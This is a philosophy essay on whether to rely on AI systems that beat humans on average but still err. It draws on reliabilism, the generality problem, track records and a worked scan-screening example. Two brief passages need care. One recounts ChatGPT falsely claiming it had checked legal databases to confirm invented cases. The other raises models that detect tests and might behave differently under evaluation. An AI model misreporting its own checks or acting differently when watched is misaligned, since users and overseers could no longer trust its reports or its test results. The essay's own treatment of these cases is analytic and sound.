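# Trusting fallible AI systems that outperform humans on average: reliability, process and human baselines

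## The problem and its basic terms

An AI system outperforms people at a task when it gives the right answer more often than they do on the same cases. It can still be wrong in cases that a competent person would get right. The question of when to believe or rely on such a system belongs partly to epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief. Hospitals, road regulators and people who type their symptoms into a chatbot also face this question in practice.

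A hypothetical case illustrates most of the problem. A hospital tests a program that reads scans and answers either "disease" or "no disease". On 1,000 past cases in which later tests settled who was ill, the program is right in 950, while the hospital's doctors, reading the same scans without help, are right in 900. The program then answers "disease" for a new patient, but the doctor looking at the same scan sees nothing wrong. The questions are whether the patient and the doctor should each believe the program, and whether the hospital should adopt it.

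The error totals, 50 for the program and 100 for the doctors, may be enough for some purposes, but they don't show whether the two err on the same cases. The program's 50 errors might all be among the 100 cases that the doctors also got wrong, so that using the program only removes mistakes. Or none of them might be, so that the program fails 50 patients whom the doctors would have diagnosed correctly. The totals also don't show how much harm each mistake does, or which types of case the mistakes fall in.

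Real systems raise the same difficulty. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, on 100 questions that doctors had sent to specialists and 1,000 altered versions of them. A panel of 29 physicians had rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. In a separate trial, 101 American generalists wrote treatment plans for the same 100 cases, sometimes without AI, sometimes with a chatbot the researchers supplied and sometimes with any tool they liked. They did better when they had access to AI, but even those who used it scored below the leading models working alone.

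On average, then, the leading models outperform the human generalists they were compared with. Yet across the 24 systems in the main analysis, the advice carried potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than four in five of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out a necessary test. Both the comparison with humans and the harm rates call for some caution, because the generalists were answering questions of a kind they would normally refer to others, and the panel judged potential harm on paper.

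### Three questions

People who ask whether to "trust" the screening program may mean any of three things.

A patient with one result wants to know whether to believe it. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus asks a similar question about chatbot text, namely whether a reader should accept it without confirmation from another source. He uses "trust" in an everyday sense. When a shop's website lists a product as out of stock, he believes it, plans accordingly and would tell anyone who asked, but he would not be shocked to learn that the site was wrong.

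The hospital has a different problem because it is choosing a policy, which it has to judge by results over thousands of scans rather than by any one patient's result. The program might read those scans itself or advise the people who do. The hospital has to consider the number of each kind of error as well as the total, because nobody thinks a missed tumour and a needless biopsy are equally bad. It also has to consider what it would do without the program, and whether its staff would notice when the program went wrong.

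Another question is whether the program can be trustworthy in the way a person can. A colleague who misreads a scan through carelessness has let the patient down, but a program that misreads one may only have malfunctioned.

These questions can have different answers. A hospital may have excellent reasons to adopt the program while a doctor has an excellent reason to reject its answer on this scan, for example because the patient has a metal implant and none of the 1,000 test patients did. A patient may reasonably believe one answer from a program whose rare mistakes are so disastrous that no hospital should buy it. In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) accepts that generative AI (systems that produce text or images on request) gives accurate answers with high probability, but argues that it is not a trustworthy source of information because its answers could too easily have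 been false. These two claims are consistent, whether or not he is right. The 950 correct answers bear most directly on the hospital's question, and using them to answer the other two requires further argument.

### Trust and reliance

The third question depends on the distinction between trust and reliance. The philosopher Annette Baier illustrates it in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) with a local shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves. Customers may have no choice but to keep buying there. They can still rely on other people's behaviour because new security guards will frighten off poisoners, but they no longer trust those people. In her account, trust is reliance on another person's good will, which is why it can be betrayed. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, did not rely on his good will in this way, so he could have disappointed them by sleeping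 in one morning without betraying their trust.

Reliance does not require certainty. Carolyn McLeod's *Trust*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adopts Richard Holton's view that relying on something to happen means planning on the supposition that it will, which a person can do while having doubts. Not relying on something is also different from distrusting it. In an example from the University of St Andrews, people do not rely on a table to tell the time, but that does not mean they distrust it.

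We can also rely on people without trusting them. Pritchard describes a slapdash tax adviser whose boss regularly audits his work. A client who knows about the audits has good reason to rely on the adviser but no reason to trust him. A hospital that checks a sample of the program's readings every month is in much the same position. McLeod remarks that, past a certain point, the more we monitor a person, the less we trust them. Monitoring does not reduce reliance in this way, and it usually gives us better reason to rely.

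Most philosophers accept that trust is reliance "plus some extra factor", in Katherine Hawley's phrase. They agree that the person one trusts must be competent and willing, but disagree about why that person is willing. Baier's answer is good will. This has well-known difficulties, since people trust strangers without supposing that the strangers wish them well, and a swindler relies on his victim's good will without trusting the victim. Russell Hardin proposed instead that trustworthy people have their own interest in keeping the relationship going. McLeod objects that this describes only reliability, because an employer might treat his staff well for years from a motive that would appal them if they knew of it. Others explain the willingness by moral commitment or virtue.

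Other theories, known as "risk-assessment" views, omit the extra factor and hold that to trust someone is to judge that the risk of relying on them is low. If trust is only a judgement of low risk, a machine's error rates largely settle the third question. If trust requires the right kind of motive, a better score cannot make the screening program trustworthy, because it does not give the program that motive. Much of the disagreement over "trustworthy AI" comes from people who hold different theories of trust and could agree about every error rate. Pritchard avoids some of this disagreement by speaking of "object trust", the attitude of a skydiver to a parachute, which on his account consists largely of reliance.

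### Justified belief, testimony and track records

The patient's question is about justification. A belief is justified when the person who holds it formed it in a good way. A belief can be true without being justified, as when someone guesses the right diagnosis.

Alvin Goldman proposed an influential theory of justification in 1979, now called process reliabilism. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly yields true beliefs. Perception, memory and careful reasoning mostly lead to true beliefs, while wishful thinking, hunches and hasty generalisation often lead to false ones. Goldman proposed that justification consists in this difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) sets out the theory at length.

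Whether a belief is justified therefore depends partly on how it was formed. Suppose Arthur has good grounds for two claims that together imply a third, but he believes the third only because he hopes it is true. His belief is unjustified because those grounds did not help produce it.

Reliability here is the share of a source's or method's outputs that are true, over a stated range of cases. Over the hospital's 1,000 cases, it is 0.95 for the program and 0.90 for the doctors. A patient who believes whatever answer the program gives is using a belief-forming method of her own, which over those cases is exactly as reliable as the program. Process reliabilists set no precise threshold of reliability for justification, but it lies well above one half and need not reach 1, so both figures would probably pass. They also allow that more reliable methods give more justification, so believing the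 program would seem to be better justified than believing the doctors, provided that the hospital's 1,000 cases are the right ones to count.

The patient, however, has only been told how the program performed on 1,000 scans. In philosophy, testimony is a statement offered as true, in or out of court, on which a hearer forms a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* contrasts two people who report that your team won last night, a stranger and a friend you know to be a reliable sports reporter. You are plainly justified in believing the friend, but philosophers disagree about whether you are justified in believing the stranger.

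Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony themselves. Their opponents hold that a hearer may believe what people say unless she has a defeater, which is evidence that the statement is false or that its source is unreliable in this case. Reductionists worry that this rule permits gullibility, and their usual example is an anonymous blogger whom nobody has any particular reason to doubt. Their opponents reply that the reductionist standard is too strict, because a traveller who asks a passer-by the way to her hotel seems entitled to believe the answer, though she knows next to nothing about him.

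People disagree about whether a program's output counts as testimony, since a program may have no beliefs to be sincere about. But the demand for positive reasons to trust a source still applies to it, and a track record is the obvious way to meet that demand. A track record is a source's past answers, checked for accuracy by means that do not depend on the source. For example, if a friend often says he has a new puppy, one can visit him and look.

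A check on an AI system's answers must be independent of the system. In 2023 a judge in the United States fined two lawyers for citing court opinions that ChatGPT had made up. As Magnus recounts, one of them had asked the chatbot whether the cases were real and got the reply that it had confirmed them in legal databases. It had not consulted any database and had no way to do so. The lawyer had only obtained a second answer from the same source, and no number of such answers would have established a track record.

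A source's good track record may seem to justify not only believing its answer but deferring to it, which means adopting the answer because it is the source's. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) sets out the argument that if a source reliably does better than you, mixing your own opinion into its answer risks making the result worse, so you should adopt its answer outright. Lange rejects this conclusion and thinks users should weigh an AI system's answer together with their own reasons.

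### Training and opacity

The screening program's developers trained it on examples instead of writing rules such as "a shadow wider than five millimetres means disease". They began with a large collection of scans with known diagnoses and a mathematical function containing a great many adjustable numbers. They fed in a scan, compared the output with the known diagnosis, and used a procedure that adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After very many repetitions, the function gives the right answer for most of the examples and, if training has gone well, for new scans that resemble them. Training a language model starts in the same way, except that the known answer is the next word of a text. Parsons's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* gives the example of medical writing, where the word "pneumonia" reliably follows certain signs, such as a fever together with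 a cloudy patch on a chest X-ray. Developers then train the model further, partly on people's judgements of its output. Nothing in this procedure requires the function to use the features that a doctor would look for. It can use any regularity that lowers the error, so if most of the diseased scans came from one machine, it may rely on traces that the machine leaves in its scans.

A system is opaque when people cannot follow or check its steps from input to output. A trained function of this kind is opaque even to someone who has all its numbers, because the numbers are not reasons. Companies also keep many details of their systems secret, but Magnus argues that even if he knew them all, he could not form a sensible expectation of how likely a given answer is to be true. Patients cannot follow most of their doctor's reasoning either, but according to Lange, human experts work within a shared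 framework that lets others reconstruct at least some of their reasoning.

If people cannot inspect the steps, they have to rely on measured performance, which is hard to measure for a chatbot. The screening program has one kind of input, two possible answers and, we assume, a fixed version. A chatbot takes any question in any wording, and its developers may change it between conversations. When it stops making a widely publicized mistake, it may have improved in general, or the developers may have patched that one answer. Magnus concludes that a single percentage of true outputs for chatbots would make no sense. That seems right for chatbots as a class, though one can measure a named system on a stated set of cases, as Wu and colleagues did. But every model they tested did worse when physicians changed details of a case that didn't affect the correct treatment, so even a careful measurement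 may not apply to the next patient, whose doctor will describe the same illness in other words.

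## Which measure of reliability applies to a single answer

The screening program's 95% may not fit the hospital's next patient either. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 test patients had scars from an old operation, which can look like disease on a scan. Call these the rare cases and the other 900 the common ones. The results break down like this:

| | Cases | Program right | Doctors right |
|---|---|---|---|
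| Common | 900 | 882 (98%) | 810 (90%) |
| Rare | 100 | 68 (68%) | 90 (90%) |
| All | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 900 (90%) |

The program is more accurate overall because it is more accurate on the common cases, which make up nine-tenths of the total. On the rare cases it makes 32 mistakes, while the doctors make 10. A hospital that gave the common scans to the program and the rare ones to the doctors would get 882 + 90 = 972 right, more than either gets right alone.

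Suppose a patient has such scars. The program was right in 95% of all cases and in 68% of cases like hers. Both figures are correct because each covers a different set of cases, called a reference class. But she has only one answer and wants to know which figure applies to it.

### One answer, many processes

Under process reliabilism, whether the patient's belief is justified depends on how reliable the process behind it is, so she can't use the theory to determine whether she is justified until someone settles which measure of reliability applies. Goldman required a process that starts from other beliefs, as reasoning does, only to yield mostly true beliefs when the starting beliefs are true. The starting beliefs must also be justified. So if the patient misreads the screen, the error is in her starting belief, not in her habit of believing the program, but this leaves open how reliable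 that habit is.

Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, argue that reliabilism does not determine which success rate applies to a single belief. The events that lead to a belief happen only once, so they have no success rate. Only a kind of process has one, because it can happen again, and any single event belongs to a great many kinds. In their example, Smith looks out of a window and sees a maple tree. She is forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. She may also be judging a tree by the shape of its leaves. Because the window pane is a solid obstruction, she is also identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which sounds very unreliable.

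The patient can likewise be described as believing this program, believing this program about a scarred patient, or believing a computer on a Tuesday. Someone who consults a chatbot can be described as believing this model, believing it about an unusual illness, or believing it when prompted in these words. Each description covers a process with its own ratio of true to false answers. The generality problem is how to say which process's reliability counts.

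In 1985, Richard Feldman described two ways to go wrong in defining the process whose reliability is being measured. If the process is too narrow, such as "believing what the program answered about this patient at noon today", it has only one instance, so it is perfectly reliable if the answer is true and perfectly unreliable if it is false. If the process is too broad, such as "believing a computer", well-founded and badly founded beliefs all get the same reliability rating.

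Conee and Feldman want a general principle, although a sensible description is easy to find case by case. They compare the reliabilist to someone who claims that "the suitable type" of horse wins races and finds out which type was suitable by looking at the winners. The principle must also pick processes whose reliability matches how justified the beliefs are, without covertly using some other standard of justification, for example by dividing all beliefs into those based on good evidence and those based on bad. They examine candidates from common sense, psychology and the context of conversation, and call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

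### Statistical and psychological solutions

The breakdown of the 1,000 cases suggests dividing the cases for as long as doing so changes the reliability figure. James Beebe proposed a version of this principle in 2004. He starts with all the cases in which the same kind of mind or machine solves the same kind of problem by the same procedure. A factor F is statistically relevant if it changes the probability of a true belief, that is, if P(true | T and F) differs from P(true | T), where T is the class so far. He divides by every relevant factor and stops at the broadest class that no relevant factor divides further. For the screening program, scarring is relevant because it lowers the figure from 95% to 68%, but the day of the week presumably isn't.

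This procedure fails because F could be the factor "the answer was true", a case Dutant and Olsson (2013) consider in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*. Among the rare cases, this factor separates 68 true answers from 32 false ones. The probability of truth is then 1 in one group and 0 in the other, so no factor could be more relevant. Any class that mixes true and false answers can be divided in the same way, so the procedure can't stop at a mixed class. Either it never stops and gives no answer, or it makes every true belief perfectly reliable and every false one perfectly unreliable. In the second case, reliability is no different from truth, and a lucky guess counts as justified.

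Dutant and Olsson try several repairs. One is to ignore factors that change reliability by less than a set threshold. But the reliability of a mixed class always differs by at least one half from that of either its true answers or its false ones, so any reasonable threshold still allows the class to be divided into true and false answers. Another is to ban factors defined by the outcome, as the philosopher Wesley Salmon did when he faced a similar problem about the probability of single events. This rules out "the answer was true" but still allows factors that depend on luck. Suppose that Smith calls any tree with biggish leaves a maple. Her method is bad, but it does well when there happen to be maples nearby, and "near some maples" is a statistically relevant factor that doesn't mention whether she is right. Her careless belief would then count as justified. Dutant and Olsson also show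 that the procedure can end in different classes depending on which factor one divides by first.

Kampa, in *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, thinks they gave up too early. He allows a narrower class only if it differs from the broader one in the problem solved, the procedure used or the kind of system that carries it out. Suppose three of a process's five instances give true beliefs. Those three solve the same problem in the same way as the two false ones, so Kampa groups all five together and puts the reliability at three-fifths. This avoids the collapse, but it also seems to rule out too many narrower classes, since fog affects how well people recognise ducks without changing their procedure. Kampa answers that fog changes what reaches the eye, and that inputs partly define the problem.

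On that answer, scarring counts too, because scans of scarred patients are different inputs. But any set of scans is a set of inputs, including the set that the program happens to read correctly. If reading those scans is a problem of its own, the program is perfectly reliable at it, and the collapse returns. Kampa says that only "cognitively relevant" factors may go into the description of a problem, which presumably excludes whether the program reads a scan correctly. But most of what we were looking for was a rule that tells us which factors are relevant.

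Erik Olsson's own solution, in *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem* (Olsson 2016), is psychological rather than statistical. He starts from the finding that people prefer categories of medium breadth. For example, they call a kitchen chair a chair, not a piece of furniture. He expects them to describe Smith as "seeing a tree" for the same reason, and so to agree about how reliable she is. He cites experiments by his colleague Martin Jönsson in which people largely agreed on how to describe such episodes, and in which their ratings of reliability correlated closely with their ratings of justification.

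Goldman objected in correspondence that the verdict on reliability can change each time a process is described more narrowly. For example, John recognises Susan across a room by sight, which is reliable. Something partly blocks his view, and sight is unreliable when the view is partly blocked. But her face is in plain view, which makes the process reliable again. Olsson replies that such exchanges soon end. We can then take the narrowest description anyone has offered, check whether the process it describes is reliable, and use the broadest description that gives the same verdict.

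This may well be how people talk, and Olsson says he is describing how people classify processes, not how they should. But for the scarred patient, it makes the verdict on reliability depend on whether anyone has mentioned scarring. If nobody has, she "got it from the program", which is reliable. The hospital needs to know how often the program is right about scarred patients, and that rate is the same whether or not anyone mentions scarring.

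### Is it everyone's problem?

Some philosophers reply that it is unfair to single out reliabilists. Dutant and Olsson trace the reply to Juan Comesaña, who argued in 2006 that many rival theories of justification share the problem, and to Michael Bishop, who called it "everybody's problem" in 2010. Comesaña's examples include evidentialism, Conee and Feldman's own view that a belief is justified when it fits the believer's evidence.

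The patient's case shows why the reply is plausible. Her evidence might include both the 95% and the 68%. An evidentialist has to say how strongly the two figures together support the belief that she is ill, which requires deciding which class of past cases bears on hers. Anyone who thinks a hearer needs positive reasons to believe a source has to make the same decision if the reason is a track record.

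As Dutant and Olsson observe, a reply of this kind doesn't tell anyone how to classify a process. It settles at most whether the problem is a reason to prefer another theory. For judging AI systems, I think the reply is largely correct, so dropping reliabilism doesn't avoid the problem. Whatever justification turns out to be, anyone who relies on a measured success rate must choose which cases to measure.

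### How wide a range?

Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, points out that even if we agree that the process is "believing this program", we still have to decide which of its possible uses to count. He uses evidence from machine learning to argue that the usual assumption, that all of them count, can't be right.

Almost every trained system is unreliable over all possible inputs. Most possible arrangements of pixels are meaningless static, and an image classifier will usually label them anyway. Counting only realistic pictures doesn't help much. In 2019, Michael Alcorn and colleagues tested a classifier on vehicles turned to different angles. It did perfectly on the usual views but got 97% of the possible poses wrong, labelling a school bus on its side as a snowplough, for example. Changes in the world can also make a system unreliable. Software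 that predicted demand for products worked well until the covid-19 pandemic changed what people bought. Yet people do seem to get justified beliefs from such systems in ordinary use. If they do, reliability must depend on some smaller range of cases.

A sceptic about AI could deny that these beliefs are justified, but many natural abilities would fail the same test. Some birds, for example, recognise a mate by beak colour alone, which works in the wild but would fail over a wide enough range of objects. A more moderate critic could keep the full range and instead narrow the process to "believing this program about patients without scars". Buijsman replies that most theories sort processes by what happens in the believer, who reads and accepts the output in the same way every time. Beebe's theory does allow the narrower process, but that is the theory that collapses.

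Peter Graham would limit the range of circumstances to normal ones, meaning those in which a process acquired its function. For a trained system, these would presumably be circumstances like its training data. But developers can leave ordinary things out of the data. Researchers found that a few pieces of tape on a stop sign made a vision system read it as a speed limit. The designers' intentions are no better as a guide, since designers may hope for far more than they achieve, or for less. The latter seems to have happened with GPT-3, a language model that could do many tasks its makers probably hadn't planned for. Counting whatever we would ordinarily call normal isn't enough either. Software that classified faces by gender was right about 99% of the time for white men and 65.3% of the time for the group on which it did worst. All of those faces were normal, so a single figure for normal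 faces would mislead nearly everyone.

Buijsman proposes to restrict the range in two ways. One is by similarity of input, so that for a given face we count faces that resemble it. Computer scientists have measures for this. A measure he cites adds up the differences between two inputs, feature by feature, after dividing each difference by how much that feature usually varies:

dist(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

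Here x and x′ are the two inputs, k runs over the features (such as pixels, or age and income), and MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, which measures how widely feature k varies. Dividing by MADₖ keeps features measured in large numbers, such as income, from outweighing the rest. Only plausible changes count, so we can ignore how the software handles a face with three eyes.

The other restriction is by content. If the output is "hammer", we count only the cases in which the system outputs "hammer" or should have, because a system can be good at recognizing hammers and bad at recognizing printers. Suppose that 200 of the hospital's 1,000 patients were ill, and that the program missed 20 of them and gave 30 false alarms. It answered "disease" 210 times and was right in 180, or 86%. It answered "no disease" 790 times and was right in 770, or 97%. Buijsman would add the 20 missed patients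 to the first group, which gives 180 out of 230, or 78%. That is a fair measure of how well the program identifies the disease, but the 86% is more relevant to a patient who has just been told she has it, because the program told all the patients it missed that they were healthy.

He adds that the system must be reliable over the range for a reason, such as its training, and not by luck. The range must also be reasonably large, and we must not choose it by looking at where the system succeeds. Otherwise someone who adds two numbers when asked to multiply them could claim to be reliable for 2 × 2.

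This gives roughly the right result for the scarred patient, provided that the measure of similarity puts other scarred patients close to her. It might not, because two scans can be nearly identical pixel by pixel and still differ in the one small scar that misleads the program. Choosing a measure means deciding which similarities matter, which is the generality problem again in numerical form. There is still some progress, because a hospital can write down its measure before it runs its test, and others can then criticise the choice.

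### Narrow classes have little data

A narrower class resembles the patient more closely but contains fewer people, so the estimate of the program's success rate is less precise. With 882 right answers in 900, its true success rate on common cases probably lies between about 97% and 99% (the usual 95% confidence interval). With 68 in 100, its rate on rare cases could be anywhere from about 58% to 76%. If four of the scarred patients were children and the program was right about three of them, its measured rate for scarred children would be 75%, but the interval would run from about 30% to 95%, too wide to be of much use. None of the 1,000 patients had a metal implant, so there is no figure for a patient who has one.

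A hundred rare cases are too few to measure the program's success rate very precisely, but they can be enough to show whether the program or the doctors do better. A gap of 22 patients is much more than chance would normally produce, so the hospital can be fairly confident that its doctors do better on scarred patients. If the test had included only ten such patients, with the program right on seven and the doctors on nine, the gap of two would have been very weak evidence that the doctors do better.

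Anyone who divides 1,000 cases by age, sex, scanner, month and postcode after seeing the results will find some groups in which the program did badly by chance and others in which it did well by chance. The extreme version is to divide the answers into true and false ones, as in Dutant and Olsson's proof. It is safer to define the classes in advance, on grounds unrelated to the results, and to collect more cases for any class that looks worrying. When that isn't possible, a figure for a somewhat broader class is often a better guide, even though it fits the patient less well.

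### What the average tells one patient

The first case is a patient who can't tell which class she is in, perhaps because she had an operation as a baby and nobody ever told her. If patients like her are as likely to have scars as the test patients were, the program's chance of being right about her is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.68 = 0.95. This average already allows for the possibility that her case is rare, and the doctors' figure is still only 90%, so it would be a mistake for her to trust the program less because rare cases exist. Once she reads the answer, however, she knows more, and if the answer is "disease", the relevant figure becomes 86%.

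If she does have scars, a reliabilist who uses the narrow range will say that her belief came from a process that is right only 68% of the time. Buijsman accepts that someone who has no way of knowing that a system is unreliable in her case may be doing the only rational thing in believing it, yet lack justification in the reliabilist's sense. This sounds less harsh if we separate whether she was sensible from whether her method was a good one for her case.

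The average also depends on the mix of patients. At a specialist clinic where 40% have scars, the program would be right in 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.68 = 86% of cases, and the doctors would still be right in 90%. The doctors are more accurate whenever more than about 27% of patients have scars. A patient therefore learns little from a published average unless the test included a similar mix of patients to her own clinic's.

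But a patient who knows about her scars has evidence that the program is less reliable in cases like hers, and that evidence is a defeater for the 95% figure. She should use the 68% figure, even though it is uncertain, and prefer the doctors' reading. The hospital can do the same for everyone if it can identify scarred patients before it decides who reads the scan. It doesn't have to identify them perfectly. Sending a rare case to the doctors gains 0.22 of a correct answer on average, and sending a common case by mistake loses 0.08, so the policy increases the number of correct answers as long as there are fewer than 2.75 mistaken referrals for every correct one. Staff may not recognise the right cases, however. Buijsman cites a finding that people who used a simple model to predict house prices, and who didn't know how such models work, relied on it more for unfamiliar kinds of house, where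 it was less accurate.

A user can also see when the program and the doctor disagree about a scan. Exactly one of them is then right, because there are only two possible answers. If they never made the same mistake in the test, they disagreed on 150 scans and the program was right on 100 of them (67%). If they shared as many mistakes as the totals allow, they disagreed on 94 and the program was right on 72 (77%). So a doctor who sees nothing wrong on a scan that the program has marked "disease", and who knows nothing else about the case, should still think the program more likely to be right, but with much less than 95% confidence. The hospital could refine this figure by counting only the disagreements in which the program answered "disease". If the doctor knows that the patient has scars, the doctor is more likely to be right, since doctors were right in at least 76% of the disagreements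 on these rare cases.

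## Trusting a source that no reliable process produced

The hospital got all of these figures by checking the program's answers, without needing to know how the developers had built it. A source can work well despite a very unpromising origin. Suppose an apprentice who knows nothing about clocks fits gears together by guesswork. Nearly every clock he makes is useless, but one keeps good time. That clock is reliable even though his way of making clocks isn't. Someone who knows only how it was made should expect it to be wrong, but someone who has compared it with an accurate clock every day for a year can rely on it.

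This clock meets Buijsman's requirement that a system be reliable for a reason and not by luck. The apprentice was lucky to hit on the right gears, but their ratio explains why the hands keep time now and will keep time tomorrow. Nothing similar explains why a stopped clock is right when someone happens to look at it. Process reliabilism also sets the clock's origin aside, because it evaluates the process that produces the belief (reading the clock) and not the process that produced the clock. Graham's view gives less support for trusting such a source, because he measures reliability in the circumstances in which a process acquired its function, and a source that came together purely by chance would seem to have no function.

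A source's origins are still useful evidence. They may be the only evidence available before anyone tests the source, and afterward they can suggest where the test results will stop applying. If the apprentice used wooden gears, the owner should worry about damp weather, and if the developers of the screening program trained it only on adults, the hospital should worry about its accuracy on children.

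### Reliable statements without reliable beliefs

A person can also be a reliable source for odd reasons. Jennifer Lackey describes two such people in her book *Learning from Words* (2008). One, Stella, is a devout, law-abiding teacher who believes the creation story in Genesis but keeps her religion out of the classroom and teaches evolutionary theory. Her pupils seem to learn biology from her even though she doesn't believe what she tells them.

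Lackey's other character is Bertha, the "consistent liar". A brain lesion makes her mistake each animal on a certain list for the next one. Surgery then alters the lesion so that whenever she means to name one of these animals, she names the one before it. If the list runs "horse, deer, goat", she sees a horse, believes it is a deer and says "horse". Her two faults cancel out, so her statements about these animals are reliably true although her beliefs about them are false.

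According to *Learning from Words*, Zimmerman's (2008) review of Lackey's book, Lackey concludes that we can learn from people who are reliable as speakers even if they are not reliable as believers. Faulkner (2009), in *Review, Lackey, "Learning from Words"*, disagrees. He thinks that Stella merely connects her pupils with other people who do know about evolution, and that what we learn from Bertha isn't testimonial knowledge in the usual sense. But he grants that we could treat Bertha "as a thermometer" and believe her because her statements are reliable. Lackey and Faulkner disagree about what testimony is, but neither doubts that someone with good evidence of Bertha's reliability could find out from her which animal is in the field.

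Zimmerman objects that speakers' minds still matter in practice. Liars, flatterers and schemers vastly outnumber people like Stella, so a listener who learns that a speaker doesn't believe his own words usually has good reason to reject them. That is true of people, but it shows only that a speaker's beliefs are evidence about whether to trust his statements. A listener who has checked enough of the statements doesn't need that evidence.

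Both women are reliable only under certain conditions. Stella's accuracy depends on the curriculum and on her scruples, so her pupils shouldn't assume that it extends to what she says about the age of the Earth outside the classroom. Bertha's accuracy depends on two faults that cancel each other out. If she lost one of them, she would start to misname every animal on the list, and her past statements would have given no warning.

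As Faulkner explains, Lackey agrees with the reductionists that hearers need positive reasons to believe a speaker, but she also requires that the speaker actually be reliable. In another of her cases, a friend whom Fred rightly trusts tells him that a certain woman is an expert on birds. The woman is not an expert, and Lackey denies that Fred is justified in believing what she tells him. Zimmerman replies that nobody would criticise Fred, since anyone given such a good recommendation would have believed her too. Whoever is right about justification, people deciding whether to believe a source can rely only on the evidence they have, and the most obvious kind is a track record.

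### Track records

Suppose a source has answered n questions without a mistake. If its true error rate is p and the questions are independent of one another, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

If a source makes no errors in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its error rate, p, is the solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without an error, we can say with 95% confidence that the source's error rate is below about 1%, meaning that a source with a higher rate would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. Thirty trials without an error rule out only error rates above about 10%. A single error in 300 trials raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

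It is therefore very hard to show from a track record alone that a disastrous error is rare. Showing that it happens less than once in a million cases takes about three million trials without one. Driverless cars need enormous test mileages for the same reason.

The trial questions must also resemble those the source will face in use, and someone must check the answers by independent means. Correct answers to 300 rewordings of one question are much weaker evidence of a chatbot's reliability than correct answers to 300 different questions.

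Even a fair test can mislead if we choose the source by its score. Someone who answers 20 yes/no questions by tossing a coin has a chance of 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, of getting them all right. If a million people try, we should expect about one of them to succeed. The rule of three would put that person's error rate below about 15%, but the actual rate is 50%, so they will probably get about half of the next 20 questions wrong. The rule assumes that we picked the person before seeing their answers. Since we didn't, we can estimate their error rate only from their answers to new questions.

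A hospital can make this mistake on a smaller scale. If it tries 20 screening programs that are each right 95% of the time and make their errors independently, the highest score on a test of 100 scans will typically be 98% or 99%. On a test of 1,000 scans, it will typically be a little over 96%. The hospital should test the winner again on new scans before it believes the figure. Developers face an extreme version of this problem because training searches an enormous number of possible settings for one that gets the examples right, so they hold some examples back for testing. A language model may already have seen even a test that its developers never used to make choices, since the questions and answers may be in its training text.

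Selection sometimes leaves us with a reliable source rather than a lucky guesser. If the apprentice's master threw away every clock that lost time over a year, most of the remaining clocks would be good, because a clock can hardly keep time for a year by luck.

### Why a source cannot certify itself

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who trusts her fuel gauge although she has never checked its accuracy. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was right this time. After many readings, she has counted every one as correct and infers that the gauge is reliable. Vogel called this bootstrapping. The argument is bad because she would have counted every reading as correct even if the needle had been stuck.

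Vogel aimed the example at process reliabilism, under which every step seems acceptable. If the gauge is in fact reliable, Roxanne's beliefs about the tank come from a reliable process. So do her beliefs about what the gauge reads, and generalising from many cases is usually a sound way to reason. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the same problem affects any theory on which people can gain knowledge from a source before they know it is reliable. On such a theory, a man could apparently establish that his colour vision works by watching a slide show and noting, for each slide, that it looks red and is red.

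Roxanne needs a check that could have shown the gauge was wrong. If the gauge reads "empty" and she then puts 49 litres into a 50-litre tank, she has some evidence that the gauge is accurate. The lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether its cases were real had no better evidence than Roxanne's list. A company that uses a language model to mark that model's own answers is slightly better off, because the model may reject some of them. A source can provide evidence against itself when two of its answers contradict each other, since at least one must be wrong, but its answers can also agree and all be wrong.

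Even an independently checked record only covers the conditions in which the source earned it. Fricker, in *Unreliable Testimony*, points out that a frequently used process with a good record may still go wrong easily in a particular situation. Even a true answer in that situation would lack modal safety, meaning that the same process could easily have produced a similar answer that was false. She also imagines a mechanic who is always right about her car but hopeless at giving directions. If she asked him the way because he had been right about her engine, she would be using his record for a task it doesn't cover. A record can also stop applying when the subject stays the same, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or a company replaces the model behind a chatbot but keeps the name.

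A source that recognises tests causes a worse problem. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected laboratory emissions tests and fully cleaned the exhaust only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests would only have added to the clean record. A language model could behave similarly if it can tell a test from ordinary use, whether or not anyone designed it to do so. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. This doesn't show that the models answered differently in tests, but testers can't assume that they didn't. It is safer to check a random sample of the answers that a system gives in its ordinary work, as the hospital does every month, because the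 system can't tell which cases will be checked.

### Checking the answer itself

Some answers don't need a reliable source. If a chatbot gives 83 and 97 as factors of 8,051, anyone can check by multiplying them, and it doesn't matter how the chatbot arrived at them.

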